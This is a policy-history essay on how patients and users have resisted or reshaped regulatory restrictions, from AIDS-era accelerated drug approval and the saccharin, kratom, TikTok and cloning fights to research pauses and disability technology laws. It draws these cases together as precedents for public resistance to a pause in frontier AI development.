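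That December, FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992) made the approach a general rule. A company must show in well-controlled trials that its drug changes the marker, as for any other claim, but the link between the marker and a longer or better life need only be "reasonably likely". The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug quickly if those trials fail or the company doesn't carry them out diligently. One critic objected during the consultation that this allowed belief to replace evidence. The FDA answered that the legal standard was unchanged and that it was only deciding what kinds of data could meet it.

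Activists wanted to call the policy "conditional approval". David Kessler, who had succeeded Young as commissioner, chose "accelerated" because insurers might refuse to pay for a drug whose approval sounded provisional.

| Change | Evidence needed | Who could get the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route | Proof of safety and benefit, normally from three phases of trials | Anyone with a prescription |
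| Treatment IND (1987) | Early signs of benefit, with the main trials well under way | Seriously ill patients with no comparable drug and no place in a trial |
| Expedited procedures (1988) | Proof of benefit from strong phase 2 trials | Anyone with a prescription |
| Parallel track (endorsed 1989) | Safety results from phase 1 | People with AIDS who could not join a trial |
| Accelerated approval (1992) | Proof of an effect on a marker that probably predicts benefit, then confirming trials | Anyone with a prescription |

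### Deregulation, industry and money

Conservatives had wanted to loosen drug regulation for years before AIDS. Vice President Bush's Task Force on Regulatory Relief endorsed the treatment IND and requested the 1988 procedures. After Bush became president, Vice President Dan Quayle's competitiveness council backed conditional approval. Some activists openly cooperated with conservatives, including Project Inform, which worked on a proposal with a conservative policy group. Liberals such as Representative Henry Waxman, whose district included West Hollywood, ended up defending the FDA against people who normally voted for them.

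Deregulation alone doesn't explain the new rules, though. Many conservatives wanted to repeal the 1962 requirement that companies prove a drug works, but that requirement survived. The new rules applied only to serious diseases, and those of 1987 and 1992 required a drug to offer something that existing treatments did not. The result was much closer to what patients were asking for. Officials probably moved so readily because of the administration, but patients' demands shaped the rules they made.

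Drug companies stood to gain from earlier sales. In September 1988 the executive committee of their trade association recommended supporting the expedited procedures, and Pink Sheet reported that the committee was particularly pleased to avoid new legislation. *The Need for the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2022), a factsheet from the biotechnology trade association BIO, says that people with HIV drove the change because they were willing to accept uncertainty in return for earlier treatment. That account is convenient for companies that now use the pathway, but it agrees with Epstein's much fuller history. Individual firms were less eager than their association. Hoffmann-La Roche, which made ddC, resisted the parallel track for years.

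Company fees are another rival explanation for the faster approvals. Mary Olson (2002) reports in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* that the FDA took about two and a half years on average to review an application between 1980 and 1992. Under a 1992 law, companies began to pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, examined 843 applications submitted from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff. The fees therefore probably explain much of the general speed-up after 1992. But they can't explain rules that came before them, and reviewing an application faster is different from accepting less evidence in it. The fees were also connected to the patients' campaign, since Olson lists AIDS activists among those whose complaints led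 to the law.

The fees also came with review deadlines, which gave advocates a date to organise around. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008) that as a deadline approaches, patient groups, investors and financial analysts start to weigh in, and that reviewers fear their criticism more than any financial penalty.

The best statistical evidence on patients' influence is the 2002 study in which Carpenter linked faster reviews to richer patient organisations and more media coverage, even after allowing for many clinical differences. The number of patient groups also mattered, though not linearly. Changes in the party or ideology of presidents, congressional majorities and oversight committees made no apparent difference, which weakens the case for attributing faster reviews mainly to Reagan and Bush.

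These are correlations, and the causation could sometimes run in the other direction. A promising new drug might attract donations and journalists to a disease and also be easier to approve. The study measures how long the FDA took, so it can't show whether a rich patient group could win approval for a drug that would otherwise have failed.

### Patients who asked for more evidence

In 1993 two trials undermined the case for approving drugs on CD4 counts. One tested the combination of AZT and ddC that the FDA had approved a year earlier. In that trial, 42 percent of patients on AZT alone became seriously ill or died, compared with 43 percent on ddC alone and 39 percent on the combination, differences small enough to be due to chance. Patients on the combination gained more CD4 cells, as patients had in the earlier trial, but they did not live longer.

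The other was Concorde, a British and French trial of whether people without symptoms should start AZT immediately or wait until they became ill. The 877 who started immediately had higher CD4 counts than the 872 who waited. After three years, 92 percent of the first group and 93 percent of the second were alive. Supporters of early treatment pointed out that 282 people in the second group had started AZT before falling ill, which would have reduced any difference between the groups. Even so, it was the largest and longest study of its kind, and it gave people without symptoms little reason to take a toxic drug.

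Some activists felt they had helped to create the problem. Mark Harrington and other members left ACT UP in 1992 to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). Harrington (1996) complains in *Access versus Answers* that Hoffmann-La Roche never carried out the follow-up studies it had promised for ddC. Once a drug was on the market, the company had little reason to pay for a trial that might show it was useless, and the FDA would find it very hard to withdraw a drug that people with AIDS were taking.

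In 1994 the same company prepared to seek accelerated approval for saquinavir, one of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. Fewer than 300 patients had taken it, for less than six months. On June 16, TAG and three other AIDS organisations wrote to Kessler and asked him not to invite the application yet. They feared that if saquinavir were approved on so little evidence, no maker of a protease inhibitor would ever run a trial to test whether its drug saved lives. They also wanted the company to offer a parallel track in the meantime.

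Other activists were furious, and Harrington recalls that TAG became the most unpopular AIDS organisation in the country. More than forty groups presented their views at an FDA hearing that September, and most opposed TAG. Brenda Lein of Project Inform told Epstein that TAG had lost touch with ordinary patients, while she answered hotline calls from people who wanted access to drugs. TAG's members, many of whom had HIV, replied that a drug nobody knew how to use was of limited value.

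Both sides could reasonably claim to speak for patients, because patients' interests differed. Someone with almost no immune cells and no other drugs left to try had little to lose by taking saquinavir, while someone in good health could wait two years and would benefit far more from knowing which drug to take first.

Kessler kept accelerated approval, and the FDA approved saquinavir under it in December 1995. But TAG secured larger trials. Hoffmann-La Roche doubled one of its main studies from 1,500 patients to 3,000, and Abbott tested its own drug, ritonavir, using a TAG design that let patients in both arms take any older antiviral they liked. In early 1996 Abbott reported that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS. Harrington, who is not a neutral judge, calls the campaign "at least a qualified success". The campaign did produce the clearest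 evidence for an AIDS drug since the original AZT trial.

### Later campaigns

At first, the new pathway helped few patients with diseases other than AIDS and cancer. Sasinowski and Varond (2016), in *FDA's Flexibility in Subpart H Approvals*, counted 19 accelerated approvals for such diseases in 24 years. Patient groups for other diseases still learned from ACT UP. One veteran of the movement argues in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* that they copied its demand for access but neglected its demand for proof.

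The Abigail Alliance went to court with much the same demand that ACT UP had made in Rockville. Frank Burroughs founded the group after his daughter Abigail died of cancer in 2001 without the experimental drug she had sought. It claimed that terminally ill patients had a constitutional right to drugs that had passed phase 1 trials. Two of three appeals judges agreed in 2006, but the full court reversed that decision in August 2007 by eight votes to two, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Supporters then turned to legislatures. The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 lets terminally ill patients request an experimental drug from its maker without the FDA's permission, although the maker can refuse.

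Women taking Avastin for advanced breast cancer tried to keep a treatment they already had. The FDA had granted the drug accelerated approval for this use in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and no gain in survival. At a hearing in 2011, patients testified that Avastin was keeping them alive, but the FDA commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, withdrew the breast cancer approval that November. The drug stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer.

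Families of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, had more success in 2016, when the FDA approved the drug eteplirsen. Its main study had only 12 patients, and the drug raised levels of a muscle protein they lacked to less than one percent of normal. Parents and boys in wheelchairs filled the advisory committee's meeting. The committee narrowly voted against the drug, as FDA reviewers had advised, but Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, overruled them and granted accelerated approval. The company missed its original 2021 deadline for the trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit.

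After patients won approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited their access to it. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021, after a campaign by the Alzheimer's Association, because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Outside advisers had almost unanimously rejected the evidence that it slowed patients' decline. In April 2022, Medicare decided to pay for it only within clinical trials. The FDA had dismissed a warning in 1992 that insurers might treat accelerated approvals as experimental, which is roughly how Medicare, the largest insurer, treated Aduhelm. Few patients ever took the drug, and its maker, Biogen, announced in January 2024 that it would abandon it.

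People with ALS, a disease that usually kills within a few years, campaigned for the drug Relyvrio. An FDA advisory committee voted against it in March 2022. Unusually, the committee met again that September, and it supported the drug after the company promised to withdraw it if a larger trial failed. The FDA then granted ordinary approval based on one trial of 137 patients. The larger trial failed in March 2024, and the company withdrew the drug a few weeks later.

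These cases suggest that pressure from patients matters most while the evidence is uncertain. Avastin lost its breast cancer approval and Relyvrio left the market after clearly negative trials, even though patients still wanted both drugs. Eteplirsen and ddC stayed on the market without the confirmatory studies their makers had promised. A company that expects bad results can therefore protect its product by delaying the trial, and its patients may welcome the delay.

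Congress addressed this weakness in December 2022. It let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval, required companies to report their progress every six months, and simplified the process for withdrawing approval. TAG had sought something similar in 1994. The law didn't end the pressure for access. In July 2025 the FDA asked the maker of eteplirsen to stop shipping Elevidys, its newer gene therapy for Duchenne, after patients died of liver failure. Within two weeks the agency let shipments resume for boys who could still walk, and that November it restricted the approval to them. The 1988 procedures also remain in the Code of Federal Regulations, with amendments.

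### What set the AIDS campaign apart

The severity and urgency of their disease can't explain why people with AIDS achieved more than other patients. ALS kills about as quickly as untreated AIDS, and the women who defended Avastin had advanced cancer.

Organisation is a better explanation. Epstein observes that people with heart disease who want to campaign must first find one another, whereas gay men with AIDS already had newspapers, clinics, political clubs and experience of protest. Many people without the virus campaigned beside them, and they were the majority in a survey of 413 members of ACT UP's New York chapter. In the terms of Carpenter's model, unusually many citizens were pressing the agency per patient. The activists were also well educated, and they used their education to learn the science. Louis Lasagna, who chaired a federal committee on drug approval, remembered a polite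 woman with breast cancer who testified in moderate tones, followed by about fifty AIDS activists who dangled their watches to show that time was running out. He swore that the activists had read everything he had ever written.

The same advantages shaped what the movement asked for. In *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda*, activists demanded full votes on research and FDA committees. Those who got seats were mostly white men with degrees. In 1989 Black and Latino people made up 42 percent of American adults with AIDS but 20 percent of participants in the government's trials. Women and people of colour in the movement often cared more about whether patients could afford a doctor at all, and the disagreement helped split several ACT UP chapters.

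People with AIDS also had a source of power that isn't among the seven conditions. The people who restricted their access to drugs needed their help. Researchers couldn't test a drug without volunteers who took it as instructed. Patients who shared pills or bought ddC from a buyers club made the existing system work worse for everyone, which gave officials a practical reason to negotiate. Users of commercial AI have much less of this leverage, since a regulator can enforce a pause without their cooperation.

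Finally, the patients could demand specific drugs. AZT, ddI and ddC already existed, a company could make them and an agency could release them, and the patients expected to be dead within a few years if they waited. This helps explain why they mobilised even though most were prospective beneficiaries, who should have been hard to mobilise on the reasoning about AI restrictions so far. Someone who hopes that a stronger AI model will discover a cure can't yet name a drug that anyone is withholding.

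## Bans that users fought, and pauses that held

AIDS activists mostly wanted drugs that patients couldn't yet get. People should be easier to mobilise when the government threatens to take away something they already use, and some have made officials back down within weeks. But TikTok had more than 150 million American users in 2024, and Congress still voted to ban it unless its Chinese owner sold it. Some restrictions on biological research lasted months or years with hardly any public resistance.

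### Saccharin

On March 9, 1977, the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin, because a Canadian study had found bladder cancer in rats that ate it. American Heritage's *The FDA Targets Saccharine* (2025) puts the rats' dose at the equivalent of 800 cans of diet soda a day. A 1958 law known as the Delaney clause required the FDA to prohibit any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Most sweetened diet foods and drinks then relied on saccharin, according to Resources, an environmental policy magazine.

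Diabetics, dieters and the companies that sold to them protested at once. The industry's Calorie Control Council bought full-page newspaper advertisements urging readers to write to Congress. Time reported that saccharin soon accounted for two of every three letters and calls in some congressional offices. Members introduced at least half a dozen bills in a week to override the ban or soften the Delaney clause.

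Many of the same people had accepted a very similar ban eight years earlier. In 1969 the government banned cyclamate, then the leading artificial sweetener, after it too appeared to cause cancer in rats. Officials at first planned to keep it available to diabetics as a medicine, but they dropped that exemption in 1970, and no comparable revolt followed. The obvious difference is that cyclamate users could switch to saccharin, which had no substitute left by 1977. The two bans come close to a natural experiment on how much substitutes matter, though by 1977 the industry had already lost one sweetener and was better prepared to defend the other.

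That November, Congress passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977), which stopped the government from restricting saccharin for 18 months, ordered more studies and required warning labels. The act did not change the Delaney clause. A Senate aide told Time that members dreaded having to vote on how much cancer to allow in food. Making an exception for one product spared them that vote. Congress kept renewing the suspension, and the FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991.

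Scientists later found that saccharin harms rats' bladders through a reaction in their urine that doesn't happen in people. The government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens, and in December 2000 President Clinton signed a law that ended the warning labels, according to Food Engineering. The protesters of 1977 were right about the risk, but they couldn't have known that, and they would probably have sent the same letters if saccharin had been dangerous.

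### Kratom and telehealth

Kratom is a Southeast Asian tree whose leaves act as a stimulant in small doses and a sedative in larger ones. Some Americans take it for chronic pain or to help them stop using opioids. On August 30, 2016, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) announced an emergency ban that would put the leaf's two main active chemicals in Schedule I, the most restrictive category of controlled drugs, alongside heroin. The Congressional Research Service's *DEA Scheduling Actions on Kratom* notes that the agency cited 660 calls to poison centres about kratom over six years.

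The DEA has to give only 30 days' notice before using its emergency power, and the courts can't review its use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026). Kratom users therefore had a month to fight the ban, and could fight it only by political means. They marched to the White House on September 13, according to *Kratom Use Within the Context of the Evolving Opioid Crisis*. HuffPost reported that more than 140,000 people signed a petition, about 50 House members wrote to the agency, and eleven scientists took their concerns to Senator Cory Booker.

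The DEA withdrew the plan on October 12. Its spokesperson, Russ Baer, told Scientific American that the agency had never withdrawn an emergency ban before. Baer cited "a large volume of phone calls from the American public", along with messages from scientists and letters from Congress. Susan Ash, who had founded the American Kratom Association, said the news left her in shock. Sellers had also campaigned, and a joint press release from the American Kratom Association (2016) and another kratom group gave the industry part of the credit.

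The agency still called kratom dangerous, and six states still banned it. The withdrawal was a response to pressure, not a scientific finding that kratom is safe, as *Is kratom contributing to deaths in polypharmacy cases?* points out. But the campaign seems to have changed what officials thought they had to prove. The federal health department later rescinded its own request for a ban in a letter that *Kratom Abuse Potential 2021* quotes. The department wanted a valid prediction of how many users would suffer if they lost kratom, including people in severe pain and people who might go back to deadlier opioids.

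When the DEA took up kratom again in 2026, it did not target the leaf. It targeted products with concentrated 7-OH, a chemical that occurs in the leaf in trace amounts and that manufacturers can produce at much higher strengths. At least six people in Los Angeles had died in autumn 2025 after overdoses linked to synthetic kratom. *The DEA Is Cracking Down on Kratom* (Cara, 2026) reported that the American Kratom Association supported the ban this time. The July notice set a limit of 0.05 percent 7-OH for the plant, or half a milligram per gram. The order that takes effect on December 9 sets it at one milligram per gram for solid products, according to EconoTimes (2026). The narrower ban protects people who use the leaf and helps leaf sellers by removing a competing product that was hurting the leaf's reputation.

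The DEA also faced a slower dispute over telehealth. A 2008 law, named after an 18-year-old who died from painkillers he obtained online, generally requires a doctor to examine a patient in person before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. In March 2020 the agency suspended that requirement because of the pandemic. Patients began getting stimulants for attention disorders, and buprenorphine for opioid addiction, from doctors they had never met in person.

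In March 2023 the DEA proposed permanent rules for prescribing controlled drugs by telemedicine, which were looser than the law before the pandemic but stricter than the pandemic rules. Patients would have needed to see a doctor in person before getting a stimulant such as Adderall or more than a 30-day supply of buprenorphine. The proposals drew 38,369 comments in a month, according to DEA's *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025). On May 10, a day before the public health emergency ended, the agency extended the pandemic rules in full. It did so again in October 2023, November 2024 and December 2025.

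The number of comments may have mattered as much as their content, because the DEA couldn't have read and answered them all in the six weeks it had. Each extension also made the next one harder to refuse. By 2024 patients were getting about 16 percent of controlled-drug prescriptions at 258 health organisations, more than 7 million in all, without a prior visit. The DEA warned of a "telemedicine cliff" if the rules lapsed, and Medicare offered a precedent. When Congress let Medicare's separate telehealth rules expire in September 2025, remote visits by patients in the traditional programme fell by 24 percent in 17 days. The DEA's temporary exception had created a group of beneficiaries that barely existed in 2019, much as Social Security turned pensioners into a political force.

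The DEA settled the matter on December 2, 2026. *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) lets doctors go on prescribing controlled drugs to patients they have never met, but requires them to register. Only certain specialists, such as psychiatrists and hospice doctors, can register to prescribe the most tightly controlled medicines, which include stimulants. The rule takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the pandemic arrangements run alongside it until August 15.

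After receiving 6,475 comments on an earlier draft, the agency dropped a plan to register telehealth companies themselves. It also decided that checking every state's prescription records was impracticable and required checks in fewer states. ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, applauded the rule, though Vaidya (2026), in *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances*, reports that some telehealth lobbyists think parts of it could reduce access. Patients and the companies that serve them kept most of what the 2023 proposals would have taken away, but the comment totals don't show which group had more influence.

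### Laetrile and TikTok

Laetrile, a substance made from apricot kernels, had a devoted following among American cancer patients in the 1970s, although nobody had shown that it worked. The FDA banned shipping it across state lines. In 1972, after police arrested a California doctor for prescribing it, supporters formed the Committee for Freedom of Choice in Cancer Therapy. Several of its leaders belonged to the John Birch Society, a far-right group that already had chapters nationwide.

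The movement did best in state legislatures. Alaska legalised laetrile in 1976, and more than twenty states had done so by the early 1980s. But most of the supply came from Mexico, and no state could legalise importing it or shipping it in from elsewhere. Patients also sued, and a federal judge in Oklahoma let the terminally ill import laetrile for their own use if a doctor signed an affidavit. In 1979 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that the legal test of safety and effectiveness has no meaning for terminally ill patients. Further litigation kept the import scheme going until 1987.

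By then the drug had failed a trial at the Mayo Clinic and three other cancer centres, which reported in 1982 that among 178 patients it had cured nobody, had not slowed the disease and had left several people with dangerous levels of cyanide in their blood. Laetrile's supporters were already organised, and severe illness made their cause urgent. They won a good deal of state legislation, but the states didn't control the federal restriction. A state that disliked a federal pause on frontier AI would have the same problem, because it couldn't authorise a company to train a model that federal law prohibited.

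TikTok's users were far more numerous, and each had far less at stake. In early March 2024 a House committee took up a bill to ban the app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok showed users a notice that warned of a "total ban", asked for their ZIP codes and directed them to call their representative. Some offices received more than 20 calls a minute and a few turned off their phones, according to reporting quoted in Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam*.

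The committee approved the bill that same afternoon, 50 to 0. Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) attributed the unanimity partly to anger at the campaign. One Democratic aide complained that the calls could be blocking constituents who urgently needed help. The House passed the bill six days later, 352 to 65, Fortune (2024) reported. Its Senate prospects looked uncertain for a few weeks, and Jalonick (2024), in *TikTok regulation bill's future looking wobbly in Senate*, reported that the calls continued, including one threatening to shoot a senator. In April the House attached the bill to a popular foreign aid package, which became law. The final version gave ByteDance about nine months to sell, up from less than six in the first.

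The calls may have hurt TikTok's case, but they probably didn't decide the vote. Leaders of both parties backed the bill before the calls began, and President Biden had indicated that he would sign it. Legislators could also tell worried callers that the company had misled them, because users would keep the app if ByteDance sold it. Saccharin users had no such option. And because TikTok had prompted the calls, even sincere ones were easy to dismiss as part of a lobbying campaign. AI companies could show every chatbot user the same kind of notice, but this precedent suggests that they should hesitate.

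The law was then barely enforced. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 2025, and TikTok went dark for about half a day before President-elect Trump promised a reprieve. Once in office, he ordered officials not to enforce the law and kept extending the order, the last time by 120 days in September 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*. Trump had a large following on TikTok and believed the app had helped him with young voters, so its users may have mattered more to him than they had to Congress. He also had to consider trade talks with China and a Republican donor with a large stake in ByteDance.

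The sale of TikTok's American business closed on January 22, 2026. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reported that Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX would together own 45 percent of it. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, and affiliates of its existing investors hold another 30.1 percent, according to TechInformed. PYMNTS's *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership* (2026) reported that the White House lifted its ban on using the app on government devices in August because of the new ownership. Users kept the app, and Congress eventually got most of the ownership change it had asked for.

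### Defending research that had cured no one

All these people were defending something they could already buy or use. The campaign against a ban on human cloning is a better parallel for a pause in frontier AI development, because the campaigners were defending cures that did not exist.

In July 2001 the House voted 265 to 162 to make human cloning a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Almost nobody in Congress wanted to allow cloned babies, but the bill also covered cloning an embryo to take stem cells from it, which researchers hoped to turn into replacement tissue that a patient's body would not reject. It also prohibited importing products made from cloned embryos, so an American could not have brought home a treatment developed this way abroad. The House passed a similar ban in February 2003 by 241 to 155, but the Senate passed neither bill.

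Patient groups worked hard to stop the cloning bans. The Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research brought together charities for diabetes, Parkinson's disease and spinal injuries with universities and the biotechnology industry. The actor Christopher Reeve, who had been paralysed in a riding accident, testified before a Senate committee in March 2002. Two Hollywood couples whose daughters had diabetes set up another group, CuresNow, which ran television advertisements. Yet at the time, no scientist had extracted stem cells from a cloned human embryo. A team in Oregon first did so in 2013, and by then researchers had found a way to reprogram ordinary skin cells, which made cloning much less important.

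The patients had two advantages that did not depend on how strongly they felt. A controversial bill needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the patients needed only 41 senators to oppose the ban. Several senators also offered a rival bill that would ban cloned babies but permit the research, which let colleagues oppose the House version without appearing to favour cloning people. Neither bill could reach 60 votes. The dispute over abortion had already divided the chamber, and many senators would have taken the same side even if no patient had visited them. Party control explains less, since the ban stalled under a Democratic Senate in 2002 and a Republican one in 2003.

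The same patients lost when they had to change an existing policy instead of blocking a new one. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal money for embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Patient groups persuaded Congress to pass bills lifting the limit in 2006 and 2007, with many Republican votes, but Bush vetoed both. The limit lasted until President Obama removed it in March 2009. Meanwhile, the campaigners turned to the states, as laetrile's supporters had. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research after a campaign led by Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes. Unlike the laetrile laws, this got around the federal restriction, because Bush had withheld money but had not made the research illegal.

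So prospective beneficiaries can be a serious force, at least when established charities already represent them and scientists can name the technique and the diseases it might treat. The charities that fought the cloning ban still exist and could oppose a frontier pause if they came to believe stronger models would bring cures sooner, but they would be defending a much less specific promise than they did with cloning.

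### Pauses without a public fight

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody could enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions. The US government turned the precautions into formal guidelines in 1976.

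Patients had a great deal to gain from this technology. Diabetics had relied on insulin from pigs and cattle until the FDA approved a version made by bacteria with an added human gene in 1982. But in 1974 this was speculation among specialists, and Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technology, did not open until 1976. In 1977, when diabetics were writing to Congress about a sweetener, probably few of them knew that Congress was also considering laws to regulate the research that would change their insulin. Scientists themselves lobbied against those laws. By that November they could tell a Senate subcommittee that bacteria had produced a human hormone, and none of the bills passed.

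The 1974 pause may have met no resistance partly because no one was benefiting from the research, but there are simpler reasons. It lasted seven months and covered only a few types of experiment. The people who had to stop work had asked for the pause themselves, and they expected to run the discussion about how to end it.

The US pause on gain-of-function research lacked some of these advantages. Such research alters a virus to learn what would make it more dangerous. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Virologists disagreed bitterly about the pause. Some had called for limits, while others said it would delay work on vaccines. It stopped 21 projects at first, but the National Institutes of Health let ten continue, five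 on influenza and five on MERS. In December 2017, after more than three years, the government replaced the pause with a review of risky proposals.

No patient group fought for the research. The people who might have gained from it were future victims of a pandemic that might never happen, an extremely diffuse group in Olson's sense. Scientists made the argument about vaccines on their behalf and won an exemption for nearly half the work.

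Comparing these pauses with Bush's limit on stem cell funding helps to separate the possible explanations for why they held. A pause doesn't have to be short, since the gain-of-function pause lasted three years and the stem cell limit more than seven. It doesn't need the consent of the scientists involved either, because those who depend on federal grants have to comply anyway. The stem cell limit even survived well-organised and famous opponents. All three restrictions were narrow. Each covered a small part of a field, and the stem cell limit and gain-of-function pause affected only government money. Researchers therefore had other work to do and, in the stem cell case, other sources of funding. A lack of organised beneficiaries probably made the two pauses easier to adopt than the stem cell limit, but three cases are too few to establish that it was necessary.

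Amodei's proposed wait resembles the 1974 pause because it is short, it covers one use of new models, and some of the people it would bind have asked for it. But Berg and his colleagues had no paying customers to lose to a rival while they waited. A long frontier pause would be much broader than any of these precedents, and the government couldn't impose it simply by withholding grants, because private companies pay for the training.

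### The cases compared

| Restriction | Who resisted, and how | Adoption | Scope | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saccharin ban, 1977 | Diabetics, dieters and the diet-food industry, with letters and calls | Congress suspended it before it took effect | A warning label instead of a ban | The label lasted until 2000 |
| Kratom ban, 2016 | Users, sellers and scientists, with calls, a petition and a march | The DEA withdrew it after six weeks | In 2026, a ban on concentrated products only | The leaf is still legal under federal drug law |
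| Telehealth limits, 2023 | Patients, doctors and companies, with 38,369 comments | The DEA postponed them four times, then replaced them | Registration for doctors instead of a visit in person | The new rule starts in January 2027 |
| Laetrile ban, 1970s | Cancer patients and conservative activists, through state laws and a lawsuit | Already in force | More than twenty states allowed use; imports and interstate trade stayed illegal | The federal ban outlasted the movement |
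| TikTok law, 2024 | Users, at the company's prompting, with calls | Passed easily | A sale was enough, and the deadline grew longer | Trump deferred enforcement for a year, until the sale |
| Cloning bans, 2001 and 2003 | Patient charities, universities and biotechnology firms, with lobbying and advertisements | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate | The rival bill would have exempted research | Never in force |
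| Stem cell funding limit, 2001 | The same groups, through Congress and the states | Bush imposed it alone | Federal money only | More than seven years |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Almost nobody | Voluntary | A few types of experiment | Seven months |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | Some virologists, through the funding agency | The White House imposed it | Three viruses; ten of 21 projects exempted | Three years |

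In most of the disputes over products, users ended up with a milder restriction that met part of the regulator's concern, such as a label, a limit on concentration, a register of doctors or a new owner. On this evidence, people who already benefit from AI are more likely to reshape a restriction on it than to prevent one.

These cases are a poor sample, however. People remember saccharin because the protest was spectacular, and they have largely forgotten cyclamate. Asthma patients complained when the government phased out inhalers that used ozone-depleting gases, but the phase-out went ahead and few people outside medicine recall it. Kratom is the most misleading case. Congress gave the DEA its emergency power in 1984, and the agency has used it on numerous substances, but by its own account it had never withdrawn an emergency ban until 2016, when kratom users stopped one in six weeks.

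The record could also understate users' power, because officials who expect an outcry may never propose a ban, and those cases go unrecorded. Carpenter's study of drug reviews avoided part of this problem by including diseases with weak patient groups as well as strong ones. Similarly, a fair test for bans would have to start from a full list of the restrictions an agency had proposed, including the many that nobody fought.

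## What disability advocates have asked of technology

American disability organisations have more often asked the government to intervene than to leave a product alone, which is what the defenders of saccharin, kratom and TikTok wanted. Since the 1980s their main demand in technology policy has been access, meaning that disabled people should be able to use what everyone else uses. They have usually sought it through laws that bind companies and public bodies. New technology doesn't bring access by itself and has sometimes taken it away. When sound films replaced silent ones in the late 1920s, for example, deaf audiences lost the printed dialogue they had been reading.

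Advocates have sometimes promoted invention too. In the 1970s the National Federation of the Blind (NFB), the largest organisation of blind Americans, helped fund and test inventor Ray Kurzweil's machine for reading printed pages aloud. But advocates' biggest victories in Congress concerned who could use a technology, and rarely how fast it developed.

### Five American laws

The Technology-Related Assistance for Individuals with Disabilities Act of 1988 came closest to promoting technology for its own sake, but even this law was mainly about distribution. Many people had never heard of the useful assistive devices that already existed, or couldn't afford them, so the law gave states grants to help people find, try out and pay for them. United Cerebral Palsy and other disability groups lobbied for it, and Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa, whose brother was deaf, sponsored it.

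Two years later the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) addressed telephone access. Deaf people could already type to one another over telephone lines. They had largely built the system themselves after Robert Weitbrecht, a deaf physicist, found a way in 1964 to connect old teletype machines to an ordinary handset. But they couldn't call a doctor or an employer who had no such machine. Some states ran relay services, in which an operator read the typed words aloud and typed the spoken reply. At the urging of the National Association of the Deaf (NAD) and other groups, Congress required telephone companies to offer relay nationwide at all hours by July 1993, and to charge no more than for an equivalent voice call. It also told regulators not to write rules that would discourage better technology.

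Deaf organisations pushed for the Television Decoder Circuitry Act of 1990 against the wishes of the manufacturers' trade association. American broadcasters had offered closed captions since 1980, but viewers needed a separate decoder that cost about $200, and only a few hundred thousand households had bought one. Broadcasters had little reason to caption more programmes for such a small audience, and people had little reason to buy a decoder when so few programmes had captions. The act solved this by requiring a decoder in every new television with a screen of 13 inches or more from July 1993, which added only a few dollars to the cost of a set. Deaf organisations also broadened their constituency by pointing out that captions would help older people who were losing their hearing and immigrants who were learning English.

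Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act relies on the government's buying power. Congress added it in 1986 with no real means of enforcement. Blind office workers then found it harder to do their jobs as employers replaced text-based software, which a screen reader could speak aloud, with Windows and its icons. In 1995 officials in Massachusetts threatened to stop buying Microsoft's software over this. After lobbying by blind people's organisations and others, Congress strengthened Section 508 in 1998. Federal agencies must now use technology that disabled employees and members of the public can use about as well as anyone else, unless that would be an undue burden. People can complain or sue if an agency doesn't comply. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to build access into products it sells to everyone.

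By then people were starting to make calls and watch television over the internet, which the older laws barely covered. Five national groups, including the NAD and the American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD), formed a coalition in 2007 to campaign for an update, and Representative Ed Markey of Massachusetts sponsored the bill in the House. The Twenty-First Century Communications and Video Accessibility Act of 2010 requires companies to make email, instant messaging and internet calls accessible where they can do so with reasonable effort or expense. Programmes that had captions on television must keep them online. The act also restored rules that a court had struck down in 2002 on audio description, a spoken account of what happens on screen. The NFB had challenged those rules because it thought broadcasters should first read out emergency warnings and other on-screen text.

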